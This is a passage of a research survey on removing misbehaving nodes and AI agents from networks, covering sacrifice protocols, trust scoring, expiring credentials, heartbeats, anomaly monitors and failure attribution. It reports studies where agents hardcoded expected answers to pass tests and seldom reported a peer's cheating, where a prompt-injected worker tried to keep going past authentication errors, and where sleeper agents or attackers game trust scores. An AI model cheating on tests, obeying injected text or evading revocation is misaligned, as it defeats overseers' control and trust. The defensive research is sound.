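Several nodes may detect M at once, and the network should lose only one of them. An attacker could cause this by misbehaving in view of many nodes, which Moore and colleagues call a flypaper attack. Clulow and Moore suggest that each accuser wait for a random time before sending its note, which makes simultaneous notes less likely. To settle the remaining cases, each accuser can first broadcast a timestamped offer, and only the node with the earliest offer sends the final note. The later version by Moore and colleagues keeps the random delay but drops the offer. An accuser abandons its note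 if another arrives while it waits. If two nodes still send notes, the others wait long enough for both to spread, then accept the earlier one. Moore (2008), in *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks*, adds that nodes without synchronised clocks can attach random numbers to their notes and accept the note with the smallest number.

These rules work only if the notes can reach the whole network. If an attacker splits the network in two, each half can lose an honest node in removing M. After the halves reconnect, the nodes could restore every accuser except the first, provided they had blacklisted the accusers instead of deleting their keys.

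The protocol also requires the accuser to have conclusive evidence. For weaker evidence, Moore and colleagues suggest that a node estimate the probability that each suspicious act was malicious, add up the probabilities and accuse the suspect when the total reaches 1. Two acts rated at 70% would be enough, but so would ten rated at 10%, which an honest node with an unreliable radio could easily produce.

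### Stinger: a temporary and local sacrifice

Permanently silencing a car for reporting a danger would make the roads less safe, so Moore and colleagues adapted the protocol for vehicles and called it Stinger. A car that detects a misbehaving neighbour broadcasts a "sting", and nearby cars ignore both the accuser and the accused for a time. Both still receive safety messages and forward those of others, so the accuser's driver loses little.

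A sting travels only a short distance, since cars form separate clusters that may never connect. Suppose car A stings M, and cars B and C then ignore both A and M. M drives on to cars D and E, which have not heard A's sting. E stings M, and D ignores both E and M. Two honest cars have sacrificed themselves to exclude the same attacker, which the original protocol was designed to prevent. But each car accepts only the first sting it hears against a given suspect. If C later hears E's sting, it keeps listening to E, because it is already ignoring M.

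A car may keep accusing others after its first sting. Otherwise an attacker could speed along a motorway, misbehaving as visibly as possible, and use up the accusations of every honest car it passed. But a new accusation works only on cars that aren't already ignoring the accuser. If E has stung one attacker and a second arrives, E's current neighbours will ignore its warning, so another car has to sacrifice itself to sting the second attacker.

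In simulations, Stinger removed attackers faster than LEAVE but was more easily turned against honest cars.

### Sacrifice when identities are cheap

The sacrifice argument depends on membership being hard to replace, as it is for a physical sensor or a registered car. Clulow and Moore rely on a separate mechanism to prevent Sybil attacks.

Neither their paper nor the later ones by Moore and colleagues covers software agents, so the following is an inference from their assumptions. If an attacker can replace an agent for almost nothing, that agent can accuse an honest one, lose its own identity and return under a new one. Its willingness to be removed is then almost no evidence that the accusation is sincere. On Moltbook, the average owner had about 88 agents and could have sacrificed 80 of them to remove 80 others. Stinger would provide even less protection, because the attacker could wait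 out the silence or skip it by registering again. An honest accuser may have to abandon a half-finished task, and so could lose more than a dishonest one.

Another problem is that sacrifice requires the agents to have a common interest. Clulow and Moore think this is a reasonable assumption when one organisation has deployed all the nodes, but less so when individuals control them. A company that runs all its own agents can usually stop the bad one directly, so it has little need for a sacrifice. Agents that belong to different companies need a way to exclude each other, but few companies would give up an agent to protect a competitor's.

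A system could make the sacrifice meaningful again by requiring an agent to give up something scarce, such as a cash deposit or its owner's account. It could also make trust slow to earn, so that an established agent could not immediately regain what it lost by taking a new identity. That second approach would require agents to trust one another to varying degrees instead of either accepting or ignoring each other.

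### Giving a suspect's messages less weight

Müller, Meuser and colleagues (2019), in *A Trust Management and Misbehaviour Detection Mechanism for Multi-Agent Systems*, designed graded trust of this kind for connected vehicles and roadside sensors. They use subjective logic, an extension of probability that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. After r good and s bad experiences with an agent, its record is

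belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

An agent with eight good experiences and no bad ones has a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With even prior odds, half the uncertainty counts in its favour, giving a trust level of 0.9. A newcomer has an uncertainty of 1 and a trust level of 0.5.

The receiver multiplies the belief in a message by the sender's trust level and counts the remainder as uncertainty. Suppose a sender reports a gap in the traffic with a belief of 0.9. The report counts as 0.81 belief and 0.19 uncertainty if it comes from the established agent, but as 0.45 belief and 0.55 uncertainty if it comes from the newcomer. The system also discounts reports that are old or come from far away.

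When reports conflict, the system groups those that agree and treats the largest group as the reference. It classifies an agent as misbehaving if its report differs from the reference by more than a set threshold. Several low-trust agents can therefore overrule one with an excellent record, which is useful when an attacker has just taken over that agent. The peers then report the conflict to a central broker, which makes the final decision. The broker repeats the calculation, lowers the trust of those it finds at fault and, in severe cases, revokes their certificates. It can also link pseudonyms that belong to the same agent, so it can detect Sybil attacks that neighbours would miss.

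Müller and colleagues simulated the traffic of Cologne with 10% of agents misbehaving. In one setting, the mechanism flagged about 45% of the misbehaving agents' reports and 10% of the honest agents' reports. They calculated that if the mechanism examined each agent's reports in batches of three and excluded the agent when it flagged all three, it would exclude 76.1% of misbehaving agents and 1.49% of honest ones after 45 reports each. The calculation treats errors as independent, but an honest agent with a faulty sensor may make the same error every time, and the mechanism would then exclude it much sooner.

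### Scoring and disconnecting language-model agents

Several recent systems apply similar ideas to language-model agents that work together on a question. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) gives each agent a score between 0 and 1, learned from its contribution to earlier answers, and weights its output in the team's answer by that score. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), the system's owner first tests the agents on questions with known answers, then squares each agent's accuracy to get its trust score. An agent that is right 90% of the time scores 0.81, so it outweighs three agents that are each right half the time, which score 0.25 each and 0.75 together.

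In that system, the weighting depends on the language models following instructions in their prompt to rank peers by trust and use the weighted result instead of the simple majority. Each agent still reads the suspect's message, and a prompt injection in it might cause the agent to disregard the scores. *BlindGuard* (2025) avoids this risk by cutting a suspect's communication links in both directions. The remaining agents then produce new answers using only messages from neighbours that are still connected.

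A system can also disconnect an agent because of its record. *To trust or not to trust* (2025) filters individual messages and removes an agent when more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 queries have broken the rules. This identified every attacker in the tests and flagged no honest agent when there was no attack. Under one attack on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, filtering and removal together cut the attack's success rate from 90.3% to 1.8% when the agents worked in a chain, and from 80.5% to 1.6% when they formed a tree. The message filter may account for most of this reduction. An attacker that broke the rules in three of every four messages would never reach the threshold for removal.

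Stopping an attack doesn't necessarily restore the benefit of having several agents. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes GPTSwarm, a system that adjusts the links between agents to improve their results. When some agents were adversarial, these adjustments largely reversed the damage, bringing performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, back towards that of a single agent. A user might therefore have done about as well by asking one agent.

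Trust scores also help against attackers who return under new identities, but only if newcomers start with little trust. *SGTO-MAS* (2026) corrects for overconfidence in agents with a short history, but *DynaTrust* (2026) starts every agent at the full score of 1.0, which would help an attacker who could keep registering new ones. DynaTrust has a jury of highly trusted agents judge each suspect, weights their votes by past trust and current confidence, and updates the suspect's score after each verdict. It targets sleeper agents, which behave well until a particular query triggers an attack, but a sleeper could earn a place on the jury before then.

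*MeshHeal* (2026) comes closest to exclusion by neighbours. It isolates agents whose work has deteriorated by comparing their scores with those of peers on the same type of task. In a test with two degraded and four healthy agents, run with each of two pairs of language models, it isolated only the two degraded agents with both pairs. A fixed pass mark also isolated the degraded agents, but with one pair it isolated all four healthy agents too. The comparison works only while the reference peers are healthy, and no attacker tried to manipulate the scores in the test.

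## Credentials that lapse unless they are renewed

Accusations by neighbours and revocations by an authority take effect only when they reach the verifiers. A credential that lapses unless someone renews it can be removed without sending a message. When the renewer stops, the credential expires, and every verifier with a working clock rejects it, including those that no message could have reached.

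Rivest (1998) concluded in *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* that the lists were unnecessary in most cases. He argued that verifiers should decide how recent a credential must be, because they bear the risk of accepting a bad one. An electronic lock on a sensitive room might require proof of employment no more than a day old, which a list published weekly can't provide. The simplest proof is a certificate issued that day, which someone fired the day before can't get. Rivest also wanted the person making the request to fetch the new certificate, so that a busy verifier would not have to look up everyone who contacts it.

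He proposed that each certificate carry two dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the first date and expects it to remain good until the second. A service that lets agents read public documents could accept a certificate between the two dates, while a payment service could require one that is still guaranteed.

Rivest handled stolen keys separately. The owner would use the key to sign a note declaring it invalid and send this to a bureau. Other key holders would show verifiers a recent statement from the bureau that it had received no such note about their keys. The bureau still has to be told about the theft, just as an issuer has to be told that an employee has left. Renewal therefore still requires messages, but only one renewer needs to receive them. That renewer can be a central authority, the agent's neighbours or the agent that started it.

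### Renewal by an authority

The CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate issuers and browser makers, is shortening the maximum lifetime of website certificates. Its *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which no member voted against, will cut the limit from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The first reduction, to 200 days, took effect on 15 March 2026, according to Hicks in *47-Day TLS Certificates*. The forum argues that revocation works only if several parties act promptly, and that status checks can be slow or fail, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

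Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last only 160 hours, according to *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026). These certificates remain optional because some customers have not fully automated their renewals. The default lifetime will fall from 90 days to 45 over the next few years.

A hijacked agent could do a lot of damage in 160 hours, so credentials for software usually expire much sooner. SPIFFE is a standard for identifying running programs, and its companion software, SPIRE, issues their credentials and replaces them automatically. These credentials typically last one hour, according to Deochake. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests, as one option, tokens that last about five minutes. If the authority refuses to refresh such a token, the agent loses access within that time.

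Shorter lifetimes mean more renewals. If N agents each renew when their credentials expire, the authority handles

renewals per second = N / lifetime in seconds

If 10,000 agents each renew a one-hour token as it expires, the authority handles 10,000/3,600, or about 2.8, renewals a second. With five-minute tokens, it handles 10,000/300, or about 33. The shorter lifetime multiplies the load by 12 and cuts the longest time that a revoked agent can keep its access from an hour to five minutes. In practice, agents would renew early to leave time for a retry, and renewing halfway through each lifetime would double both loads. A modern server can handle either load, but agents with five-minute tokens lose access much sooner if the authority fails.

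An agent could get around a short credential lifetime by giving its sub-agents credentials that last longer. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) prevents this with a rule that a delegated permission must expire no later than the parent's. Expiry also can't stop every job an agent has started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may have authorised a job that keeps running and never checks the token again.

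### Re-election by neighbours

In a network without an authority, members can renew each other's credentials. Moore and colleagues proposed that sensor nodes re-elect each other at regular intervals. A node needs shares of a secret from its neighbours to stay in the network, whereas in the scheme of Chan, Perrig and Song, neighbours combine such shares to expel a node.

Before deployment, the network's owner creates an access token for node A for each time period. The owner starts with the last token and hashes repeatedly, so that each token is the hash of the next:

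token(i − 1) = H(token(i))

A's neighbours know token(0), and can check the token for period 3 by hashing it three times and comparing the result. They can't calculate a later token from an earlier one, because the hash function is one-way. The owner divides each token into shares, gives one to each of A's voters, and sets the number needed to reconstruct it. In each period:

1. A asks its voters for their shares.
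2. Each voter that still trusts A sends one.
3. A reconstructs the token and broadcasts it.
4. A's neighbours check the token and deal with A for another period.

A voter that no longer trusts A deletes its shares. If A has ten voters and needs six shares, five deletions remove it. An attacker who later captures all ten voters can't bring A back, because the deleted shares no longer exist. Voters can also suspend A by deleting only the shares for the next few periods.

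Five hostile voters could also remove an honest node by withholding their shares, and six could keep a compromised one in the network. Raising the threshold makes it harder to protect a compromised node but easier to remove an honest one. An honest node that loses contact with its voters also loses its place, whereas in a vote to expel, the voters' silence would leave it in the network.

Re-election needs less storage because only A has to check the shares it receives, whereas in a vote to expel each voter has to check the others' votes. With 60 voters per node, 100 periods and 1,000 nodes, the formulas of Moore and colleagues give about 12,000 stored values per node, compared with about 48,000 for a vote to expel. But every node has to collect shares and broadcast its token in every period, even when nobody misbehaves, so re-election saves messages only when there are many attackers. A removed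 node also keeps its access until the current period ends, so quick removal requires short periods and more shares.

Moore and colleagues also designed a lighter version for nodes that can't store or combine so many shares. Each node regularly broadcasts a "buddy list" of the neighbours it trusts. The others compare the lists they receive, and each applies its own rule for how much support a node needs. A node with a strict rule might drop a neighbour as soon as one other node's list omits it, while a node with a looser rule might keep dealing with any neighbour that two others still support.

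Each node authenticates its list with a secret key that it reveals in the next period. The other nodes can check that the key belongs to a hash chain the node committed to at the start, and by then it is too late to use the key to forge a list for the previous period. Buddy lists need no shares, although Moore and colleagues expect them to work less well when many nodes move around or are unevenly spread. The lists are also open to Sybil attacks, since an attacker with three software agents could have them vouch for each other, which would satisfy any verifier that requires two supporters.

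### Heartbeats from a parent agent

In a hierarchy of AI agents, the agent that started a sub-agent can also renew the sub-agent's credentials. In Deochake's design, each parent sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, and its children can use services only while they have a recent one. If the operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and the children lose their access.

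The protocol starts with the keys. From its private identity key, each agent derives a separate pair of keys for heartbeats and a secret for creating children. When parent P starts child C, it computes

C's private key = HDDerive(P's child-creation secret, C's identifier)

binding = H(P's public heartbeat key ‖ C's identifier)

HDDerive always gives the same key for the same inputs, but C can't work backwards from its key to the parent's secret. The symbol ‖ means the two values are joined before hashing. C's credential contains its public key and the binding, which ties C to P's heartbeats so that it can't use another agent's.

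P divides time into numbered epochs of equal length. In each epoch, it hashes its public heartbeat key together with the epoch number, signs the result with its private heartbeat key, and sends this heartbeat to its children. When C requests a service, the verifier sends it a random number. C signs that number together with the epoch and P's heartbeat signature, then returns everything with its credential. An eavesdropper can't reuse the response, because the next request uses a different random number.

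The verifier accepts C if four conditions hold:

1. The heartbeat is no older than the maximum age, measured in epochs.
2. P's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The binding in the credential matches P's public heartbeat key and C's identifier.
4. C's own signature is valid.

The verifier needs only its own clock and a previously stored copy of P's public heartbeat key to do this, so it doesn't have to contact anyone.

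After P stops, its children can keep their access for at most

maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

Deochake recommends a maximum heartbeat age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds. The verifier then accepts heartbeats from the current 10-second epoch and the previous three, so if P stops just after sending one, its children have 40 seconds left, plus any clock error. A one-hour token lasts 90 times as long, which is the factor mentioned earlier, and a five-minute certificate lasts 7.5 times as long. A verifier whose clock is 30 seconds behind would extend the 40 seconds to 70.

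A parent signs one heartbeat for all its children, which keeps the renewal load low. A parent with 1,000 children signs once every 10 seconds and sends them about 17 kilobytes a second in total. If it instead gave each child its own 40-second certificate, it would sign 25 certificates a second.

The published check covers only the immediate parent. In a deeper hierarchy, the verifier must also check the levels above, or a coordinator could keep its own workers running after the root agent had stopped. The number of signatures to check therefore grows with the hierarchy's depth.

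### Testing the heartbeats

Deochake tested the protocol on its own and with sandboxed agents that used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to work on files, code and databases. Deochake, who works at a security company, is the preprint's sole author and ran the benchmarks on one workstation. With the recommended setting, a child lost access after 39.2 seconds, just inside the 40-second bound.

In one test with live agents, five workers kept calling tools after Deochake killed their orchestrator. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds he observed. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds, then stopped. The bound in this test was 20 seconds, half the bound under the recommended setting.

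In another test, a prompt injection told a worker to ignore authentication errors and continue. The worker made 20 more calls when only instructions and filters inside the agent were there to stop it. With heartbeats, the model still followed the injected text and tried to continue, but all ten attempts failed.

The largest live test used 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, the other 48 agents lost access within 16 seconds; the bound was again 20 seconds. A smaller test with three levels took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its bound of 8.

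Checking heartbeats added 0.71% to the time the agents took to complete five tasks, and they spent most of that time waiting for the language model. These experiments support the claim that the protocol is fast and cuts off a small hierarchy about as quickly as the formula predicts. Deochake did not test the protocol across data centres in different regions, where delays and outages would be harder to predict.

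### Where heartbeats fail

Each of these removals began with someone stopping the parent or its heartbeats. A hijacked orchestrator that nobody has noticed will keep sending its children valid heartbeats.

A stolen heartbeat key defeats the scheme, because the thief can keep producing heartbeats after the operator has shut the parent down. As with any stolen key, the operator then has to notify every verifier. Deochake relies on secure hardware to prevent the theft.

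To remove one child while keeping its siblings, Deochake proposes that the parent stop sending heartbeats to that child. But the published algorithms use the same heartbeat for all the children, so the excluded child could get it from a sibling and still pass all four checks. The parent could prevent this by naming the child in each heartbeat, but it would then have to sign a separate heartbeat for every child.

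Heartbeats also fail closed, so healthy agents lose access if their heartbeats don't arrive. In a simulation with 100 children, losing 10% of heartbeats at random caused verifiers to refuse only 0.15% of legitimate requests, because a child had to miss several in a row before losing access. An outage is much more serious because it stops all heartbeats at once. With the recommended setting, it would freeze a healthy group of agents after about 40 seconds, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work.

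The parent can prepare for an outage by sending heartbeats for future epochs in advance, but the children can then use them after the parent has stopped. A longer maximum age has the same drawback. Sending heartbeats by two separate routes avoids it, but helps only if the routes don't fail together. Agents can also pass heartbeats to each other. In a simulation, about 11% of agents never received any when each agent forwarded them to three others, but all agents received them when each forwarded to five.

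### Limiting the number of uses

A fast agent can carry out many operations in 40 seconds, so South suggests credentials that allow only a fixed number. After the last one, the agent has to ask the authority for a new credential, and the authority refuses if it has revoked the agent's access. An agent with a 50-use credential can carry out at most 50 operations after revocation, however fast it works.

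*The Bureaucracy of Speed* compares expiring credentials with direct cancellation in a simulation of an agent making 100 calls per time step. A credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 calls after revocation, while one limited to 50 uses allowed 50. Direct cancellation allowed 500 because the order took five steps to arrive. The agent's speed was constant, so these results only confirm the formulas. In another scenario, with ten slower agents, a limit of 60 uses allowed about 32 calls on average, compared with 30 for a time limit and 15 for direct cancellation.

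A slow agent may take a long time to use up its credential, and one that sits idle never will. It therefore makes sense to set both limits, so that the number of unauthorised operations is at most

min(n, v × TTL)

where n is the number of uses, v the agent's speed and TTL the credential's lifetime. Take a credential that allows 50 uses and expires after five minutes. An agent making one call a minute could make 5 calls after revocation, and one making 100 a minute could make 50.

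Lower limits mean more renewals. With 50 uses per credential, 2% of operations require a renewal, and with 10 uses, 10% do. An agent making 100 calls a second on 50-use credentials would have to renew twice a second. The limit also doesn't restrict how harmful each operation can be, so a hijacked agent with one use left could still delete a database.

Someone other than the agent has to keep the count, because a hijacked agent could lie about it. If several services accept the same credential, or several agents share one limit, they need a common record. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that the system must check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step. Otherwise, two purchasing agents could both see that one purchase remained and both go ahead. If a purchase request times out, the system has to keep counting the item against the limit, because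 the agent may already have bought it.

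## Can agents recognise and prove a peer's misbehaviour?

Short credential lifetimes and use limits restrict the harm an agent can do, but whoever renews the credentials still has to find out when to stop. Local exclusion and central revocation also begin with someone recognising misbehaviour. A peer can ignore a suspect on its own judgement, without proof that would convince others, but a central authority usually hasn't seen what happened. Without evidence it can check, the authority has to take one agent's word against another's.

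Local exclusion will remove the wrong agents if peers judge each other badly. If they judge well but can't prove what they know, a central authority will revoke credentials slowly or arbitrarily, which strengthens the case for letting peers act without it.

### Three kinds of evidence

Moore and colleagues sort evidence by whom it convinces, and some evidence convinces anyone who examines it. If a sensor node signs two messages that place it in distant locations at the same moment, every node with its public key can verify both signatures. The equivalent for AI agents is a signed request to do something harmful, such as a purchasing agent's order for $50,000 when its owner has authorised it to spend $500. The order and the owner's signed authorisation together prove the breach, so an authority can revoke the agent's credential without knowing why it misbehaved.

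Proof of this kind is rare in sensor networks because it requires many signed messages, which are a heavy load for small devices, and because a bad node seldom has to produce evidence against itself. Even if agents sign every message, a signature proves only who sent it. If a coding agent signs a patch with a subtle security flaw, the authority knows which agent sent the patch but still has to establish that the flaw exists.

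Other evidence convinces only its recipient, like the message described earlier that a node authenticates with a key it shares with one neighbour. An unsigned message in a shared context (a running text that several AI agents read and add to) can have the same weakness. Suppose only agents A and B can write to the context, and a line appears telling a third agent to delete customer records. A knows it didn't write the line, so B must have, but nobody else can tell which of them did. If ten agents can write there, even A can't tell which of the other nine wrote the line. The operator can solve this by having software record the author of every line, but an outside authority then has to trust the operator's log.

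The weakest evidence is testimony that the accused can deny. Moore and colleagues give the example of Watchdog, in which nodes listen to check whether their neighbours forward traffic. A listening node can't prove what it reports, and a malicious node could make the same accusation against an honest one. Moore and colleagues therefore consider it foolish to revoke a node on a single unsupported accusation.

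Claims that an agent withheld information usually belong in this last group. Messages disappear for many innocent reasons, so it is hard to prove that an agent that occasionally drops one does so deliberately. To prove that a research agent suppressed a security warning, its accuser must show that the agent received the warning, had a duty to pass it on, and did not. A signed receipt would prove that the warning arrived, but the agent can decline to sign one. The agent's operator could also reply that the software had cut the warning from a long conversation to fit the model's context limit.

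Selective reporting is even harder to prove. In *POIROT*, a 2026 test of agents that audit their own team, an agent playing a physiotherapist endorses the right treatment plan but cites the literature selectively to justify sessions that are too frequent and too intense for the patient. Checking each citation might not expose this, because they could all be genuine.

### How vehicles catch false data

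Misbehaviour is easier to detect among cars than among agents that exchange text, because cars report on a physical world that their neighbours can measure. *A Transparent Distributed Ledger-based Certificate Revocation Scheme for VANETs* (Tesei, Lattuca and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three scopes of detection. A vehicle can check data for consistency by itself, cooperate with other vehicles and roadside units, or involve the authorities that manage certificates.

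In Raya and colleagues' design, a car first applies fixed rules to reject messages that are too old, claim a sender position beyond radio range, or contradict the car's own measurements, as the false traffic-jam warning mentioned earlier did. To detect false data that fits no known pattern, the car compares its neighbours' reports using a test based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread.

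Raya and colleagues illustrate the test with a crash. Cars pass on warnings that give its position, and attackers place it farther away than it is so that approaching drivers brake too late. The observing car works through the reports as follows:

1. It calculates the distance d(i) to the crash according to each reporting car i.
2. It divides d(i) by the average of the lower half of the reported distances. The result, q(i), is about 1 for an honest report and higher for an exaggerated one.
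3. It divides each q(i) by the sum of them all to get p(i), which the researchers treat as the probability that car i is an attacker. The values always add up to 1, however many attackers there are, so they are better understood as shares of suspicion.
4. It measures how far these shares depart from an even distribution.

With n reports and no attackers, each share would be 1/n. The departure from that even distribution, P₀, is

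D(P‖P₀) = Σ p(i) log₂(n × p(i)) = log₂ n − H, where H = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i)

H is the entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. Honest cars also make small errors, so the car compares the result with the departure that tolerable errors would cause, D(Pε‖P₀). It concludes that there is an attack if

D(P‖P₀) / D(Pε‖P₀) > R

where R is a threshold chosen in advance.

Suppose 100 cars report the crash and 20 of them exaggerate its distance by 30%. D(P‖P₀) is then about 0.0088. If the system tolerates half the cars overstating the distance by 10%, the comparison value is about 0.0016. The ratio of the first value to the second is 5.4, above the threshold of 2 that Raya and colleagues use. With only three attackers, the ratio falls to about 1 and the attack goes undetected.

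In the researchers' own calculation, also with 100 cars and a 10% error margin, the test detects a 30% exaggeration when attackers make up between 5% and 91% of the cars. Below that range, attackers barely change the pattern, and above it, their reports define the pattern. The test can work even when most cars are dishonest because it assumes that attackers will exaggerate the distance. It would lose that advantage if attackers might also understate the distance.

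The entropy test shows that someone is lying but not who. To identify the liar, the car groups reports with similar values and looks for outliers, which are easier to spot when the exaggeration is larger.

The checks against a car's own sensors carry over best to AI agents. An agent told that a program passes its tests can run them, and one told that a contact list exists can open the file. Comparison with neighbours is less reliable because agents may all make the same mistake, especially if they are built on the same model, as happened with o3's imaginary contact list. The entropy test also needs a quantity that every agent reports, but two correct reviews of a contract may not share a sentence.

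### Spotting a hijacked agent from its messages

Researchers compare texts statistically by converting them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning. G-Safeguard, an influential system from 2025, treats the agents as a network linked by their messages. Its graph neural network, a model that assesses each agent together with its neighbours, learns from labelled examples of attacks. When G-Safeguard identifies a compromised agent, it mainly cuts the agent's outgoing links, according to *PropGuard* (2026).

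Several successors don't need labelled attacks. BlindGuard and XG-Guard learn what normal interaction looks like and flag departures from it, while GUARDIAN follows the network over time and drops agents whose behaviour its model can't reconstruct accurately. *INFA-Guard* (2026) distinguishes the attacker from agents infected by its messages. If an apparently healthy agent suddenly looks much more likely to be infected, the system labels its most suspicious neighbour as either an attacker or another infected agent. This matters for removal because expelling only the infected agents would leave the attacker in place.

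A small pilot suggests that neighbours who each watch one agent could miss an attack that a monitor with access to every message would catch. In *SAIGuard*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a team of six agents with and without an attack on one agent's tools, and represented each agent's state as a set of numbers. No single agent's state differed by more than 3% between the two runs, but the state of the whole team differed by 51.78%. The size of that gap depends on how they combined the six states into one.

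SAIGuard is such a monitor. Before an agent acts on an incoming message, the system simulates how the message would spread through the team and measures how poorly a model trained on normal runs can reconstruct the result. It raises an alarm if the error for any agent, or for the team, exceeds

threshold = m + k × 1.4826 × MAD

Here m is the median error in normal runs, MAD is the median distance of those errors from m, and k sets the sensitivity. The system then blocks a suspicious message if it came from outside. If someone has altered a message between two agents, the system asks the sender to write it again. Shi and colleagues object to isolating agents because the team may depend on a suspected agent's work. They report that their method reduces successful attacks while preserving the team's performance.

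A high anomaly score is weak evidence for revoking a credential, even though an authority with the same messages and software could reproduce it. The score shows only that a message was unusual, and an agent that reports an unexpected problem also sends unusual messages. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (2026) questions any defence that relies on embeddings.

### Naming the agent behind a failure

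Often the first sign of trouble is a bad result, and someone has to work out from the records which agent caused it, a task researchers call failure attribution. The standard test since 2025 has been Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs in which human experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) reports that 126 of the runs came from automatically generated teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a hand-built system. Early attempts to have language models find the decisive mistake did little better than chance.

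*Who&When Pro* (2026) is its much larger successor, with 12,326 failed runs. To produce them, *Who&When Pro* replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen point and then inserts an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), a run was kept only if the error turned success into failure. Because the error was inserted deliberately, the culprit is already known and no expert has to infer it.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) compared eight attribution methods on 1,228 failed runs from the two benchmarks. All used the same model, Jev, and none had the correct answer to the task. The paper's own method, also called BLADE, did best on average over five groups of runs, identifying the right agent in 66.8% of cases and the right step in 57.6%.

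BLADE tries to separate the agent that introduced an error from those that passed it on. In one example, a program correctly identifies Braintree and Honolulu as the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. An agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. BLADE first estimates which earlier messages each decision relied on, then checks whether the agent used those messages faithfully. Finally, it uses these findings to judge the whole run. Using these estimates alone gave mixed results, but adding the checks improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

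The average combines high accuracy on planted errors with much lower accuracy on natural ones. On Magentic-One runs with a planted error, BLADE named the right agent 84.0% of the time and the right step 80.9% of the time. On the same system's natural failures, those figures were 58.6% and 31.0%. The two groups contain different runs, so other differences may contribute to the gap. Real mistakes in natural failures can also mislead, because they may not be the decisive error. When BLADE found that an agent had misused information in a Who&When run, that was the decisive error only 11.9% of the time.

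A peer would probably do worse than these methods, because it sees less. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with full records of what each agent received and produced. With the full records and the correct answer to the task, an automated investigator named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. An agent's peers normally see only its output, while its operator can also see its inputs. An outside authority will see the inputs only if the operator shares them.

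The investigator also did worse when it wasn't given the correct answer, naming the right agent in 59.1% of cases. Letting it rerun parts of the task raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% but barely helped it name the agent. Chen and colleagues compared models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which are no longer the strongest, so newer ones may score higher.

Human experts also disagreed when they labelled these runs independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible causes and that benchmarks with a single culprit make language models look worse than they are. That would partly explain the models' low scores, but it doesn't help an authority that has to decide whose credential to revoke.

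Responsibility for a failure is also different from misbehaviour. Under the rules that Chen and colleagues follow, if one agent invents a fact and another whose job is to check it misses the error, the checker is responsible. That helps a developer who wants to repair the system. But if the first agent had been hijacked, removing the checker would help the attacker. Every run in these benchmarks failed, so the tests provide little evidence of how often a method would accuse an agent when nothing was wrong.

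Sometimes no agent is at fault, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises investigators to rule out the evaluation software and the environment first, by changing one of them at a time and seeing whether the same agent still fails. It allows automated systems to rank likely causes but leaves the signed attribution to a person.

### Whether agents report a peer

An agent that recognises misbehaviour may still not report it. Researchers had hardly studied this by early 2026, when *Under the Influence* (2026) found no earlier work on how vigilant language models are towards other agents in realistic tasks.

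In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) checked whether agents mentioned a peer's confession of cheating in their final reports to the user. They formed 420 teams of three agents built on the same model and gave every agent a small programming job with five automatic tests. One test contradicted the instructions, so an agent could pass all five only by cheating, for example by writing the expected answer into the code. In 140 of the teams, a scripted fourth member announced in the team chat that it had written the expected answer into its code and that everyone did this.

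Whether an agent reported its peer's cheating depended almost entirely on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the peer in 90.0% of cases, or 96.7% when told that a human auditor read the chat, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 86.7% either way. The other five models did so in 0% to 20% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol never opened the chat, so this test could not measure its willingness to report. DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.7-Plus usually read the peer's messages but seldom mentioned the cheating. Across all models, mentioning the auditor made no reliable difference.

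The two Claude models were also the only ones that never cheated. The others would have been poor judges of this offence because they committed it too. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated in nearly every run whatever the peer said, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 78.3% with a silent peer to 98.3% after the peer confessed. Some agents justified their cheating as the team's established practice. A misbehaving agent can therefore lead the neighbours that are supposed to exclude it to misbehave as well.

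Local exclusion depends on agents warning each other, and almost none did. Agents posted in the chat in only 9 of the 140 teams, and only two agents, both Claude Opus, urged the cheating agent to confess. This may be partly because the agents had instructions not to discuss their tasks with each other and none to report misconduct. An operator could instruct agents to do both, but the experiment did not test this.

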